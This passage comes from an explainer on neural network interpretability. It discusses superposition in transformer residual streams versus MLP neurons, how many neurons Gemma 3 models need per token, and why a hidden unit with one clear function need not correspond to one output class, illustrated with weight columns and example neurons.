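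Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Linsefors doesn't expect it in MLP neurons, the hidden units in the transformer's fully connected layers, partly because it would cause too much interference everywhere at once. ResNets also have a running total, so finding superposition in them could depend on whether a researcher looks inside a block or at the sum after it.

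inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 language models to see how many neurons each has to keep for every token (roughly, a word or part of one) if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the estimate that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It does show that a single prediction can depend on a very large number of neurons.

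### One job is not one class

Cammarata's case is mostly about whether the things that activate a unit belong together, which is a different question from whether they make up one of the network's classes. The cat-and-car unit stands for neither cats nor cars, whether it mixes unrelated triggers or detects V shapes. In the made-up network, the machine unit and the wing unit each have one clear function, but neither identifies a class.

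A hidden unit can respond to a clear category that is broader or narrower than a class. Cammarata describes smaller versions of the retrained InceptionV1 in which one unit responds to many kinds of car, and larger versions in which that unit splits into units for specific cars. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include sports cars, convertibles and minivans as separate classes, so a general car unit covers several of them. A unit for sports cars seen from the front would cover only part of one class. Some units may happen to match a label closely, and large networks may have quite a few of these, but the loss doesn't require them.

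In the last hidden layer, researchers can partly check this from the weights. Unit $k$ adds $V_{ik}h_k$ to the logit of class $i$, so column $k$ of $V$ lists its effect on every class. Shone and Dunlap's example shows why effects are worth checking as well as triggers. One neuron in Llama adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same.

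A hidden unit specific to one class would have a column with one large positive entry and other entries near zero, and it would also be active for most images of that class. In the four-class network, the machine unit's column is −2 for cats, −2 for eagles, 2 for cars and 2 for aeroplanes.
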